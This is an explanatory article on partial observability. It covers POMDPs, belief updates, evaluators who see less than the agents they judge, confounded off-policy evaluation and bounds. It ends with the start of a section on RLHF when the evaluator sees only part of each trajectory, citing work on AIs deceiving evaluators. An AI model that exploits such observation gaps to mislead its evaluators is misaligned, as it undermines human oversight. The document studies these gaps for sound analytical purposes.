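# Partial observability and the gap between what an agent sees and what its evaluator sees

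## Hidden states, observations and beliefs

A process is partially observable when those who must act on it or judge it cannot see its state directly. A physician treats an infection that she knows only from symptoms and test results. A robot in an office building works out its position from corridors that look much alike. Control engineers and operations researchers began to study such problems in the 1960s. The theory later became a standard part of artificial intelligence, where it describes agents that act on sensor readings, text or other incomplete signals.

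Many of these processes involve an evaluator as well as an agent. The evaluator judges the agent's conduct or supplies its reward, as when an employer assesses work, a regulator inspects a plant, or a person rates the output of an AI system. The evaluator's observations usually differ from the agent's. For example, a builder knows what is inside a wall, but his client sees only the plaster. This gap affects both what the agent learns to do and what the evaluator can conclude. The mathematics of the gap extends that of a single observer, which is older and better understood.

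### From Markov decision processes to POMDPs

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of an agent that acts step by step in a world whose state it can see. It has four components:

- $S$, a finite set of states. A state comprises everything about the process at one moment that matters for what happens next and for how good it is.
- $A$, a finite set of actions.
- $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the transition function: the probability that the process moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.
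- $R(s, a)$, the reward function: the expected immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so knowing earlier states would not change them.

A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has seen. One run under a policy produces a trajectory $\tau$, the full sequence of states and actions, and the return of the trajectory is its total reward:

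$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. One can also read it as the chance that the run continues for another step. When the run has a fixed length, $\gamma$ may equal 1. The average return of a policy $\pi$ is $J(\pi)$, and an optimal policy maximizes $J$.

An MDP leaves plenty of room for uncertainty about the effects of actions, but none about the present. The agent has "complete and perfect perceptual abilities", in the words of Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, the article that established the hidden-state version of the model in artificial intelligence. This is the assumption of full observation. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops it. The POMDP keeps $S$, $A$, $T$ and $R$ and adds two components:

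- $\Omega$, a finite set of observations.
- $O(o \mid s', a)$, the observation kernel: the probability that the agent receives observation $o$ after taking action $a$ and landing in state $s'$. In simpler versions it depends on the state alone.

An MDP is the special case in which each state produces a unique observation that identifies it. At the opposite extreme, every state produces the same observation, so the agent gets no information about the state from what it observes.

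An agent that cannot see the state needs a memory of what it has done and observed to choose its actions well. A robot that reacts only to its latest observation does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Some randomness helps a little, because it stops the robot from repeating one mistake forever. The record of past actions and observations grows with every step, so the agent also needs a way to condense it.

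### The belief update

The condensed record is a belief, written $b$: a probability distribution over states, where $b(s)$ is the probability that the process is now in state $s$. Suppose the agent holds belief $b$, takes action $a$ and receives observation $o$. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each state $s'$:

$$b'(s') = \frac{\Pr(o \mid s', a, b)\,\Pr(s' \mid a, b)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

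The first factor in the numerator is just the observation kernel, because the old belief has no bearing on the observation once one conditions on the new state. To get the second factor, add up all the ways of arriving at $s'$, weighting each possible starting state by its old probability. The result is

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The denominator is the sum of the numerator over all $s'$, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

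Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a row of four cells. The third cell is the goal, which the agent recognises on arrival; the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into a wall stays put. The agent starts with probability 1/3 on each of the three ordinary cells, moves east and does not see the goal. Its belief over the four cells becomes (0.10, 0.45, 0, 0.45). After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, its belief becomes (0.10, 0.16, 0, 0.74). Not seeing the goal is also an observation, and it makes the agent fairly confident that it is at the far right, because from the second cell it would probably have reached the goal by now.

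The belief $b$ retains everything in the agent's history that matters for planning. Given $b$ and an action, one can compute the expected reward, the probability of each observation and the belief that would follow each observation, without knowing how the agent came to hold $b$. Two agents with different histories but the same belief therefore have the same prospects under every plan. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. The most probable state alone is not sufficient. An agent that is 51% sure of its location and one that is 99% sure can have the same best guess, but only the less certain agent has reason to stop and look for a landmark.

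Because of this, any POMDP can be rewritten as an MDP whose states are beliefs. The reward for acting on a belief is the average

$$\rho(b, a) = \sum_{s} b(s)\,R(s, a)$$

Kaelbling and colleagues argue that $\rho$ is the true expected reward because the belief comes from a correct model of the world, so its probabilities are the true ones. The agent therefore does not earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state, though it may appear to. This holds only as far as the model is correct, and an observer with a mistaken model can be pleased with a state of affairs that does not exist.

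The idea goes back to the control theorist Karl Johan Åström, who treated hidden-state control in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). Smallwood and Sondik turned it into an algorithm in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973). Their example is a machine whose internal condition the controller can infer only from its output. They proved that with finitely many steps to go, the best achievable value is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the belief. Sondik's *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* (1978) extended the approach to discounted problems without a final step.

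A plan for a fixed number of steps is a tree that specifies a first action, then a next action for each possible observation, and so on. The value of following one such tree from belief $b$ is an average over states, so it is linear in $b$. There are finitely many trees and the agent picks the best one for its belief, so the value function is the upper surface of a finite set of straight lines or planes, which is why it is a bowl with flat facets. The bowl is highest towards its corners, where the agent is sure of the state. Convexity also implies that free information never hurts a lone agent that uses it properly, because the average value over the beliefs it may end up with is at least the value of its current belief.

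### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate these ideas with a two-state problem. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the door with the reward scores 10, and opening the tiger's door scores −100. The agent can also listen, which scores −1 and doesn't move the tiger. It then hears the growl from the tiger's door with probability 0.85 and from the other door with probability 0.15. Once the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

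The agent begins with a belief of 0.5 for each side. Suppose it hears a growl on the left. The belief that the tiger is on the left becomes

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85$$

A second growl on the left raises the belief to $0.85^2 / (0.85^2 + 0.15^2)$, or about 0.97. A second growl on the right would have brought it back to 0.5. Each growl multiplies or divides the odds by $0.85/0.15$, about 5.7, so the belief depends only on how many more growls have come from one side than the other.

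If $p$ is the probability that the tiger is behind the door the agent leaves closed, opening the other door has an expected reward of $10p - 100(1-p) = 110p - 100$.

| Lead of one side in growls | Belief that the tiger is there | Expected value of opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

Being 85% sure is not enough to justify opening a door, because the penalty for a mistake is ten times the reward for a success. The expected reward for opening a door is zero at a belief of about 0.91. An agent with only one action left should open a door at a belief of 0.90 or higher, because listening, the alternative, has a reward of −1.

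An agent that must open a door at once expects to lose 45. If it can listen once first, it expects to lose 6.5 at the door and 1 for listening. It would therefore accept a penalty of up to 38.5 for listening, far more than the actual penalty of 1. The value of any information is at most 55, the difference between −45 and the 10 that a fully informed agent collects.

Information has value to an agent only insofar as it may change what the agent does. Suppose that the agent has heard one growl and must open a door next, whether or not it listens again first. With probability 0.745 a second growl agrees with the first, and opening the favoured door has an expected reward of 6.7. With probability 0.255 it disagrees, and the expected reward is −45. The average is −6.5, the same as without the second growl. The second growl is therefore worth nothing, because whatever the agent hears, it can do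 no better than open the door it already favoured. Now suppose that the agent may finish by listening again, for a reward of −1, instead of opening a door. It opens the door after an agreeing growl and listens after a disagreeing one, which averages about +4.7. Without the second growl, its best option is to listen, for −1, so the second growl is now worth about 5.7.

The agent gathers information because doing so can increase the ordinary reward it expects given its beliefs, without any separate reward for knowledge. The POMDP makes no formal distinction between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, and most actions do some of both.

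With two steps left, the optimal agent never opens a door first, however sure it is, because doing so would restart the game and leave it with one action and no idea where the new tiger is. When the game goes on indefinitely and the agent discounts later rewards, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy from a state of ignorance is to listen until one side is two growls ahead, and then open the other door. A lead of three, which the table favours, is better per door opened, with an expected reward of about 5.2 after listening penalties, against 4.0 for a lead of two. But each round then takes 5.2 steps instead of 3.7, so the average reward per step falls from 1.08 to 0.98. Discounting further favours opening a door sooner. When listening is correct only 65% of the time, the best policy waits for a lead of five.

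### How hard it is to act well

An agent can follow the optimal policy for the tiger problem by keeping a small counter. Most POMDPs are harder to solve. The set of beliefs is infinite even when there are few states, and the number of possible plans grows very rapidly with the number of steps.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, compared the difficulty of finding an optimal policy with and without hidden states. When the state is fully observed, one can compute an optimal policy in polynomial time for finite horizons and for infinite horizons with either discounted or average cost. They proved that the finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete when the state is only partially observed, even if one asks only whether some policy achieves a given total reward. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial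 in the size of the input, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that, over an infinite horizon, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether a policy of a required quality exists. This holds for total reward with and without discounting, for average reward, and for the goal of avoiding certain states. The paper also proves that approximation is undecidable, but only for the undiscounted criteria. With discounting, rewards far enough in the future count for almost nothing, so a long enough finite horizon gives the value to any desired accuracy, and only the exact comparison with a threshold remains undecidable.

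Suppose the task is to reach a target state with the highest possible probability, without discounting. No algorithm can reliably tell the POMDPs in which that probability is above 2/3 from those in which it is below 1/3, according to the survey of known results in Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues' *Computing the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026). The difficulty is that there is no general way to compute how many steps a strategy must remember to come as close to the best probability as one wishes. Fijalkow and colleagues point out that a finite number is always enough, even when an optimal strategy needs infinite memory.

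Their own contribution is to identify a class of POMDPs in which approximation is possible. In this class, the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state, so an agent that learns the state once knows it from then on. The known bound on the running time is triply exponential, so the result is about what is computable in principle. They include the tiger problem in this class. That seems right for a version that ends when a door opens, but not for the 1998 version, where the tiger moves at random after each opening and an agent that knew where the tiger was no longer does.

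Practical planners use approximations. The exact method that Kaelbling and colleagues proposed became impractical beyond roughly 15 states and 15 observations. Later methods that sample the beliefs an agent is likely to reach have handled problems with millions of states, though the worst-case results still apply.

### Learning the reward from an evaluator

All of this takes the reward function as given. For many tasks, such as writing a helpful answer or a sound piece of software, nobody can write one down, and developers of AI systems learn it from people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person compares pairs of trajectories and picks the one she prefers. The developers fit a reward model to many such choices and then train the policy to score well on it. The usual assumption about the choices is Boltzmann rationality: the evaluator prefers $\tau$ to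 $\tau'$ with probability

$$P(\tau \succ \tau') = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-\beta\,(G(\tau) - G(\tau'))\big)}$$

where $\beta > 0$ measures how sharply she discriminates. With $\beta = 1$, she picks between equally good trajectories at random, prefers one that is better by 1 about 73% of the time, and one that is better by 2 about 88% of the time. The formula also works in reverse. From the frequency of her choices one can recover the difference in return between any two trajectories, and hence the whole return function up to an additive constant, which is all that is needed to find the optimal policy. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, review this result and add that real people are not Boltzmann-rational, so it describes a favourable case.

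It is also favourable because the returns in the formula are those of the trajectories themselves, so the evaluator must have seen what happened. The standard POMDP cannot represent an evaluator who has not, because its only observer is the agent and the reward depends on the true state whether or not anybody sees it. When an evaluator judges the agent, there are two observers, each with its own observation kernel and belief, and the reward that shapes the agent's policy depends on what the evaluator observes and believes. In the setting that Lang and colleagues analyse, the agent sees the state perfectly and only the evaluator is uncertain. The agent's actions still determine which states occur, and therefore what the evaluator sees.

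## Two views of one process, and what the narrower view cannot settle

When an agent and an evaluator observe the same process, each step produces two signals. In state $s$, the agent receives a signal $x$ with probability $O_A(x \mid s)$, and the evaluator receives a signal $y$ with probability $O_E(y \mid s)$. Either probability may also depend on the latest action, which distinguishes an evaluator who watches the agent work from one who sees only the results.

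The agent may see more than the evaluator, as when a clinician examines a patient and an auditor later reads the chart. The evaluator may also see more than the agent, like an examiner who holds the answer key. Often each sees something the other does not. For example, a sales representative knows what he promised on the phone, and his manager knows which customers later cancelled.

### Comparing two views

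When signals are noisy, "seeing more" needs a definition. The evaluator's signal is a garbling of the agent's if one could produce it from the agent's signal by adding noise, without looking at the state. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) gives the condition as a formula. In the notation used here, there must be a rule $g(y \mid x)$ such that, for every state $s$ and every signal $y$,

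$$O_E(y \mid s) = \sum_x g(y \mid x)\, O_A(x \mid s)$$

In the tiger problem, for example, a listener who hears the growl from the correct door 65% of the time has a garbled version of the signal that a listener with 85% accuracy receives. If the better listener reverses her report with probability 2/7, her reports are correct with probability $0.85 \times 5/7 + 0.15 \times 2/7 = 0.65$.

The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that this definition coincides with usefulness. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents his theorem as the equivalence of three conditions on a pair of signals, here the agent's and the evaluator's:

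- The evaluator's signal is a garbling of the agent's.
- Any decision strategy that is possible with the evaluator's signal is also possible with the agent's.
- Every Bayesian decision-maker, whatever her prior and whatever her losses, does at least as well with the agent's signal.

If one signal is a garbling of another, the holder of the better signal can do at least as well in any decision, because she can add the noise herself and then do what the holder of the worse signal would have done. Surprisingly, the converse also holds. If the evaluator's signal is not a garbling of the agent's, there is some decision for which the evaluator's signal is better.

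Many pairs of signals are incomparable in this sense. Suppose a parcel never left the warehouse (state 1), got lost on the way (state 2) or arrived (state 3). The warehouse clerk sees only whether it left, and the customer sees only whether it arrived. The clerk's signal is the same in states 2 and 3, and adding noise to it cannot create a difference between them. The customer's signal does differ between those states, so it is not a garbling of the clerk's. The clerk's signal is not a garbling of the customer's either, because hers is the same in states 1 and 2 and his is not. If the three states are equally likely and the question is whether the parcel left, the clerk is always right, while the customer can be right at most two times in three on average. If the question is whether it arrived, the customer is always right and the clerk has the lower accuracy. Neither signal is better for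 every question, but the two together identify the state exactly.

Blackwell's order depends only on each signal's own kernel and ignores how the two signals' errors are related. A precise thermometer dominates a crude one, but if their errors are independent, the crude reading still adds a little information to the precise one. Similarly, an agent whose signal dominates the evaluator's signal may still not know what she has seen. It knows that only if her signal is a function of its own.

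The order also concerns a single decision about a single state. An evaluator who judges a policy over thousands of cases may need only the proportions of the states, and noise is less of an obstacle to estimating those. If the growl comes from the correct door 85% of the time, the long-run share of growls on the left is $0.15 + 0.7q$, where $q$ is the share of rounds with the tiger on the left, so an evaluator who knows the error rate can work out $q$. The customer, in contrast, can wait for ten thousand parcels without learning what share of the missing ones left the warehouse. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) proposes an order that reflects this difference. It agrees with Blackwell's order wherever that order ranks two signals, also ranks some pairs that Blackwell's leaves incomparable, and puts at the top any signal that identifies the distribution of states exactly.

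### Three neighbouring problems

An evaluator may have all the data but lack the skill or time to read it, like someone with ten minutes to review a long computer program. This differs from a gap in observation because an ideally patient and competent reader could reach the right verdict from the same signals, so training or more time would help. If even that reader could not, training and time would make no difference, and the evaluator needs a different signal. The two problems are easy to confuse in practice because a hurried reader makes much the same mistakes as one who is missing half the pages.

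Not knowing the reward function $R$ is a different problem from not knowing the state $s$, which an evaluator with a partial view can face even if she knows $R$ perfectly. A visitor at a dog show may see every dog perfectly, and so know $s$, but have no idea what the judges are looking for, which is $R$. The two problems combine when someone infers an evaluator's values from ratings she gave on partial evidence, because a low rating may reflect what she dislikes or what she missed.

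The agent may also be unable to see how well it is doing. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) models this case as a monitored Markov decision process (Mon-MDP), which splits the world into an environment that generates rewards and a monitor that determines whether the agent sees them. The monitor has its own states and actions, and using it may reduce the agent's return. At each step the agent receives either the true reward or a blank, but the hidden rewards still count towards its return.

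Their example is a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large coin at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the large coin and leave the button alone, but the agent cannot learn this without pressing it. A common way to make agents explore is to start them with high estimates for anything untried and lower those estimates with experience. Here, the agent keeps collecting the small coin because it is closer and nothing the agent has observed has lowered the high initial estimate.

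Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the agent does. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) define the set of worlds that the agent cannot distinguish from its own. These worlds have the same states, transitions and monitor, and differ only in their rewards. They look for the policy with the best worst-case outcome across these worlds. Suppose going up leads to gold bars, while going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest and the agent cannot observe which. The agent goes up, even when the chest is there. Kazemipour and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds such a policy with a polynomial amount of experience.

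Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested ways of handling hidden rewards with a simulated robot that waters eight plants on a grid. Watering a dry plant earns 1, watering a wet one loses 1, and asking to see the reward subtracts 0.2. An agent that counted every hidden reward as zero kept asking at every step. An agent that discarded hidden rewards asked whenever it watered. An agent that learned to predict hidden rewards from the visible ones soon stopped asking and earned the most. However, Mohammedalamen and Bowling also found cases in which this agent wrongly extended what it had learned to unmonitored situations.

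The Mon-MDP assumes a truthful monitor, so an agent can detect when it has received no reward signal. But an evaluator with a partial view usually returns a verdict whether or not it has adequate evidence, and the verdict doesn't show whether the evidence was adequate.

### Several observers in one model

The standard model with more than one observer is the decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. It has one set of states, and each participant has its own actions and observations. Transitions depend on everyone's actions, and a joint kernel gives the probability of each combination of observations. The whole team shares one reward function. An evaluator can be modelled as a participant whose actions are her verdicts or instructions. If her goals differ from the agent's, each needs a separate reward function, and the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game.

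Planning for a team is harder than planning for one agent. A lone agent can condense its history into a belief and plan from that, but a team member must also consider what the others have observed, because that determines what they will do, and what they believe about its own observations. Since no single belief summarises the situation for everyone, a planner must choose a complete rule for each member that maps the member's own history to an action, and the rules must work well together. With two actions, two possible observations and five steps, each member has $2^{31}$ such rules, about two billion, and a team of two has $2^{62}$ combinations.

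Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that the finite-horizon decentralized control problem is NEXP-complete, even with only two agents. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Some of these problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so NEXP-complete problems, which are the hardest in the class, are intractable in the worst case. The single-agent problem is PSPACE-complete, and its intractability is widely conjectured but unproven.

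An evaluator who only watches has an easier task. If she knows the transitions, both kernels and the agent's policy, she can apply Bayes' rule to her record to get a belief over whole trajectories. This calculation is well defined, though it may take a lot of computation. The more serious difficulty is that she rarely knows all these things and has to learn them from the same partial record.

### What no amount of data can settle

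Each hypothesis about the world implies a probability for every record the evaluator might receive. If two hypotheses imply the same probabilities, any procedure she applies to her records gives each answer equally often under both. More records don't help her separate the hypotheses, because they only make her surer of probabilities that both share. If the quantity she wants differs between the two, no method can estimate it reliably from her records. Statisticians call such a quantity "not identified".

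Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a treatment works. Half of its patients are severe cases and half are mild, and the clinician can tell which is which. He treats 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. The evaluator's records show who was treated and who recovered, but not how ill anyone was.

| | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated | Share treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 60% | 30% | 90% |
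| Mild | 95% | 90% | 10% |
| What the evaluator sees | 63.5% | 84% | 50% |

Of every 100 patients, the clinician treats 45 severe cases and 5 mild ones. On average, 27 of the severe cases and 4.75 of the mild ones recover, for a total of 31.75 out of 50, or 63.5%. The untreated patients are mostly mild cases, and 84% of the untreated recover. Treatment thus seems to reduce recovery by 20.5 percentage points, although it helps both kinds of patient. Treating everyone would give a recovery rate of $(60 + 95)/2 = 77.5\%$, and treating no one would give $(30 + 90)/2 = 60\%$. An evaluator who trusted the raw comparison would end the treatment, expecting 84% of patients to recover. The recovery rate would actually fall from 73.75% under the clinician to 60%.

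A second hospital could produce exactly the same records in the long run. Its patients are all equally ill, the clinician tosses a coin to decide whom to treat, and the treatment really is harmful: 63.5% recover with it and 84% without it. The best policy is to treat everyone in the first hospital and no one in the second. The true recovery rate without treatment is 60% in the first and 84% in the second, so any estimate of it from the records has an average error of at least 12 points in at least one of them.

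Severity is a confounder, a variable that influences both the action and the outcome. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the general problem: the data give the probability of an outcome among cases where the agent chose an action, but a policy-maker needs the probability of that outcome if someone imposes the action. The two differ when the agent acted on something the records omit. An agent that sees more than its evaluator and uses the extra information well therefore leaves records that mislead her. If the clinician could not have told severe cases from mild ones, the raw comparison would have been correct.

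Off-policy evaluation is the task of estimating how well one policy would do from data collected under another. Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, studied it in a POMDP in which the acting agent sees the hidden state, while the policy under evaluation may use only what the records contain. The usual method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to the recorded actions that the new policy would choose more often than the old one did. To evaluate a policy of treating everyone, one would divide each treated patient's outcome by the probability that the clinician treated that patient. With the true probabilities this works:

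$$\frac{0.45 \times 0.60}{0.9} + \frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{0.1} = 0.775$$

The evaluator does not know which patients were severe, so she can use only the overall probability of treatment, 0.5. Her answer is $(0.5 \times 0.635)/0.5 = 0.635$, the misleading figure she started with. Tennenholtz and colleagues show that in a sequential problem the error can be arbitrarily large. They also show that importance sampling from the observed history is correct if that history determines the return and predicts the next observation equally well whichever policy is acting. They consider these conditions unlikely to hold in almost any POMDP.

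### Assumptions that restore an answer

The evaluator can do better if her records contain traces of severity. Suppose each patient's file has a nurse's note and a blood test, and each indicates severity correctly 80% of the time. The evaluator does not know these error rates. She assumes only that, among patients of the same severity, the note and the test are unrelated to each other, to the clinician's choice and to recovery.

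She begins with the treated patients and splits them by the nurse's note. Where the note says "severe", 78.4% have a positive blood test and 60.9% recover. Where it says "mild", 61.5% have a positive test and 70.8% recover. Both percentages vary only because the two groups contain different shares of severe cases, and both change in proportion to that share. Any group of treated patients must therefore lie on the straight line through these two points. In the hospital as a whole, 50% of patients test positive. Extending the line to 50% gives the recovery rate that treatment would produce in the whole population:

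$$70.8 + \frac{70.8 - 60.9}{78.4 - 61.5} \times (61.5 - 50) \approx 77.5$$

The same calculation for the untreated patients gives 60%. The evaluator has recovered both correct answers without learning how ill any individual was.

This is a small case of proximal causal inference, which uses two noisy indicators of a confounder, called proxies, in place of the confounder itself. The line plays the part of what the literature calls an outcome bridge function. *Proximal Causal Learning under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) states the general version as an integral equation. With treatment $A$, outcome $Y$ and proxies $Z$ and $W$, and with other recorded variables left out, one looks for a function $h$ such that

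$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z, A] = \mathbb{E}[h(W, A) \mid Z, A]$$

The average of $h(W, a)$ over the whole population is then the expected outcome if everybody receives action $a$. In the hospital, $h$ for treated patients is about 0.48 after a positive blood test and 1.07 after a negative one. The second value is too large to be a probability, but this is not a problem because only the average matters. *Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies* (2026) uses bridge functions to recover the whole distribution of outcomes under each action, not just the average.

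Tennenholtz and colleagues observed that a process that unfolds over time can supply its own proxies for the hidden state, because the observations before and at a decision both carry information about that state and have separate errors. Their theorem expresses the new policy's expected reward using only recorded quantities, provided that there are at least as many possible observations as hidden states and that certain matrices of conditional probabilities are invertible. With two states and two observations, the previous observation must help predict the present one after every action. This condition fails if the hidden state is drawn afresh at every step, because earlier observations then contain no information about the present state.

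Tennenholtz and colleagues tested a version of the method on simulated medical data in which the doctor's mood and her impression of the patient were hidden. They generated ten million four-step trajectories in each of three simulated environments. In a typical environment, importance sampling became less accurate as the hidden variables' influence grew, and eventually ranked the new policy above the doctor's when it was worse. The estimate from the theorem stayed accurate. They also searched for cases unfavourable to the method. In one, the matrices were almost impossible to invert and the theorem's estimate became very variable. In another, importance sampling happened to be unbiased despite the confounding.

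In the hospital example, the near-failure occurs when the nurse's notes are little better than guesses. The two groups of treated patients are then almost alike, so the line must pass through two points that nearly coincide, and a small error in either point can change its slope greatly. Much of the later work tries to make better use of limited data. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2026), in *Cross-fitted Proximal Learning for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimate bridge functions for rewards and observations in confounded POMDPs, rotating the data between the two stages of estimation so that every part is used in both.

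A persistent confounder can also help. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) distinguishes confounders by their memory and shows that consistent evaluation is possible when the confounder is global, meaning it stays the same throughout a run. A long run then gives many views of a single hidden value.

The evaluator cannot check the central assumptions of any of these methods against her records, which is their weak point. If the nurse had seen the blood test before writing her note, the errors in the note and the test would be related and the line would lead to the wrong answer, but a table of notes, tests and recoveries would not reveal the problem. *Proximal Causal Learning under Unmeasured Confounding* also proposes an algorithm that constructs proxies automatically from the recorded variables. The analyst then does not have to name the proxies, but the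 assumption becomes harder to defend, because analysts usually defend it by explaining how each measurement came about.

### Bounds when the assumptions fail

Without such assumptions, the evaluator can still bound the recovery rate under each policy. She knows that 63.5% of the treated half recovered. Anywhere from 0 to 100% of the untreated half might have recovered with treatment, so treating everyone would give an overall recovery rate between 31.8% and 81.8%. The same reasoning puts the rate for treating no one between 42% and 92%. These ranges are valid for both hospitals, but they overlap too much for her to tell which policy is better.

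Sensitivity analysis narrows the ranges by limiting how strongly the hidden variable can have influenced the agent's choices. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the analyst sets a cap on the confounding and obtains the range of policy values compatible with it. One common version assumes that hidden factors multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most $\Gamma$. In the hospital, the odds of treatment are 1 to 1 overall, 9 to 1 for a severe patient and 1 to 9 for a mild one, so the correct cap is 9.

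| Policy | True recovery rate | No assumption | $\Gamma = 9$ | $\Gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 77.5% | 31.8–81.8% | 35.3–79.7% | 47.6–72.6% |
| Treat no one | 60% | 42–92% | 46.7–91.1% | 76–88% |

The correct cap hardly helps. A cap of 2 gives much narrower ranges, but both miss the truth. They also do not overlap, so an evaluator who believed that cap would confidently conclude that the treatment does harm. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* advises analysts to trust an estimate when the range is narrow and to collect more data when it is wide. In the hospital example, this advice depends on the cap, because the narrowest range in the table is also the furthest from the truth. An evaluator learns more by asking how large $\Gamma$ must be before the conclusion changes. Here the ranges begin to overlap at about 2.3, and the evaluator can ask people who know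 the ward whether an influence of that size is plausible.

Other bounds depend on different assumptions. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) presents a method for choosing treatments that accepts valid bounds from any source, and stresses that anyone using the bounds also relies on their assumptions.

For sequential decisions, *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates the worst world compatible with the confounded data and trains a policy to do well in it. The policy's value in that world is a guaranteed lower bound on its value in the real one, but the guarantee may be of little use. In the hospital, with no assumption beyond the records, treating no one has the higher worst case of the two policies, 42% against 31.8%, so a pessimistic evaluator choosing between them would pick it. Her guarantee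 would hold, because the policy actually achieves 60%, but she would do worse than the clinician she replaced.

This is a reason to compare the lower bound with current performance before changing anything. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such a rule for intensive care, where clinicians treating sepsis respond to a patient's appearance and other unrecorded cues. The rule is to adopt a new policy only if that policy's lower bound exceeds a threshold. The clinician's recovery rate of 73.75% comes directly from the records, without assumptions. With a cap of 9, both alternatives have lower bounds far below that rate, so the rule correctly leaves the clinician in charge. With a cap of 2, treating no one has a lower bound of 76%, so the rule wrongly switches to treating no one.

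### When the records would suffice but take too long

Even when the evaluator saw everything the agent saw and the answer is identified, the evaluator may need an impractical amount of data. Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, study this unconfounded case, in which the policy that generated the data used only recorded information. They require the data to include every action often enough, to come from histories that cover all the hidden states, and to contain later observations that help reveal the state. Under these conditions, they prove that a method that fits a model of the whole process needs only a polynomial amount of data if either the data-collecting policy ignored the past or each single observation is informative about the state. They leave open the case where neither holds, but conjecture that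 it is intractable.

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 confirm the conjecture. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, constructs a corridor with two lanes that look identical. At each step an agent can continue in its lane or pass through a gate that puts it in a particular lane. At the end it receives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 in one lane and 3/4 in the other. The two possible worlds differ only in which lane an agent enters if its first action is to continue. The policy under evaluation always continues, so its expected reward is 1/4 in one world and 3/4 in the other.

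The policy that collected the data often used the gates, and the two worlds behave identically after any gate, so only runs without a gate are informative. These make up a fraction $\tfrac{1}{3}(2/3)^{H-2}$ of the data, where $H$ is the number of steps. To pick the right world 90% of the time, the best possible method needs 43 runs when $H$ is 4 and 143,982 when $H$ is 24. On average, only about six of those 143,982 runs are informative. Seven fresh runs of the policy being evaluated would work as well. Jajoo acknowledges ChatGPT's help in developing the arguments and reports a formal verification of the main proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

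The data in this example cover both lanes well, and an evaluator who knows which world she is in can usually tell which lane the agent occupies. Neither fact helps her find out which world it is, because the gates destroy the evidence. *Revealing After Overwriting* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a process in which the share of informative runs falls by a factor of four with every additional step. It also examines measuring the hidden state before a reset overwrites it. If the sensor has an unknown bias, an evaluator with only these early measurements still needs exponentially many runs, because she cannot separate the bias from the quantity she wants to know. Measurements after a reset reveal nothing about the old state, but she can use them to calibrate the sensor because the distribution of states after a reset is known. With a fixed budget for both kinds of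 measurement in each run, the number of runs she needs no longer depends on the length of a run.

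## Training an agent on an evaluator's partial view

Lang and colleagues examine what an agent learns from RLHF when the evaluator sees only part of each trajectory. In their model, the agent acts for a fixed number of steps and sees every state. It is judged by a single evaluator with fixed values, who cares about what really happened but receives only an observation of each state.

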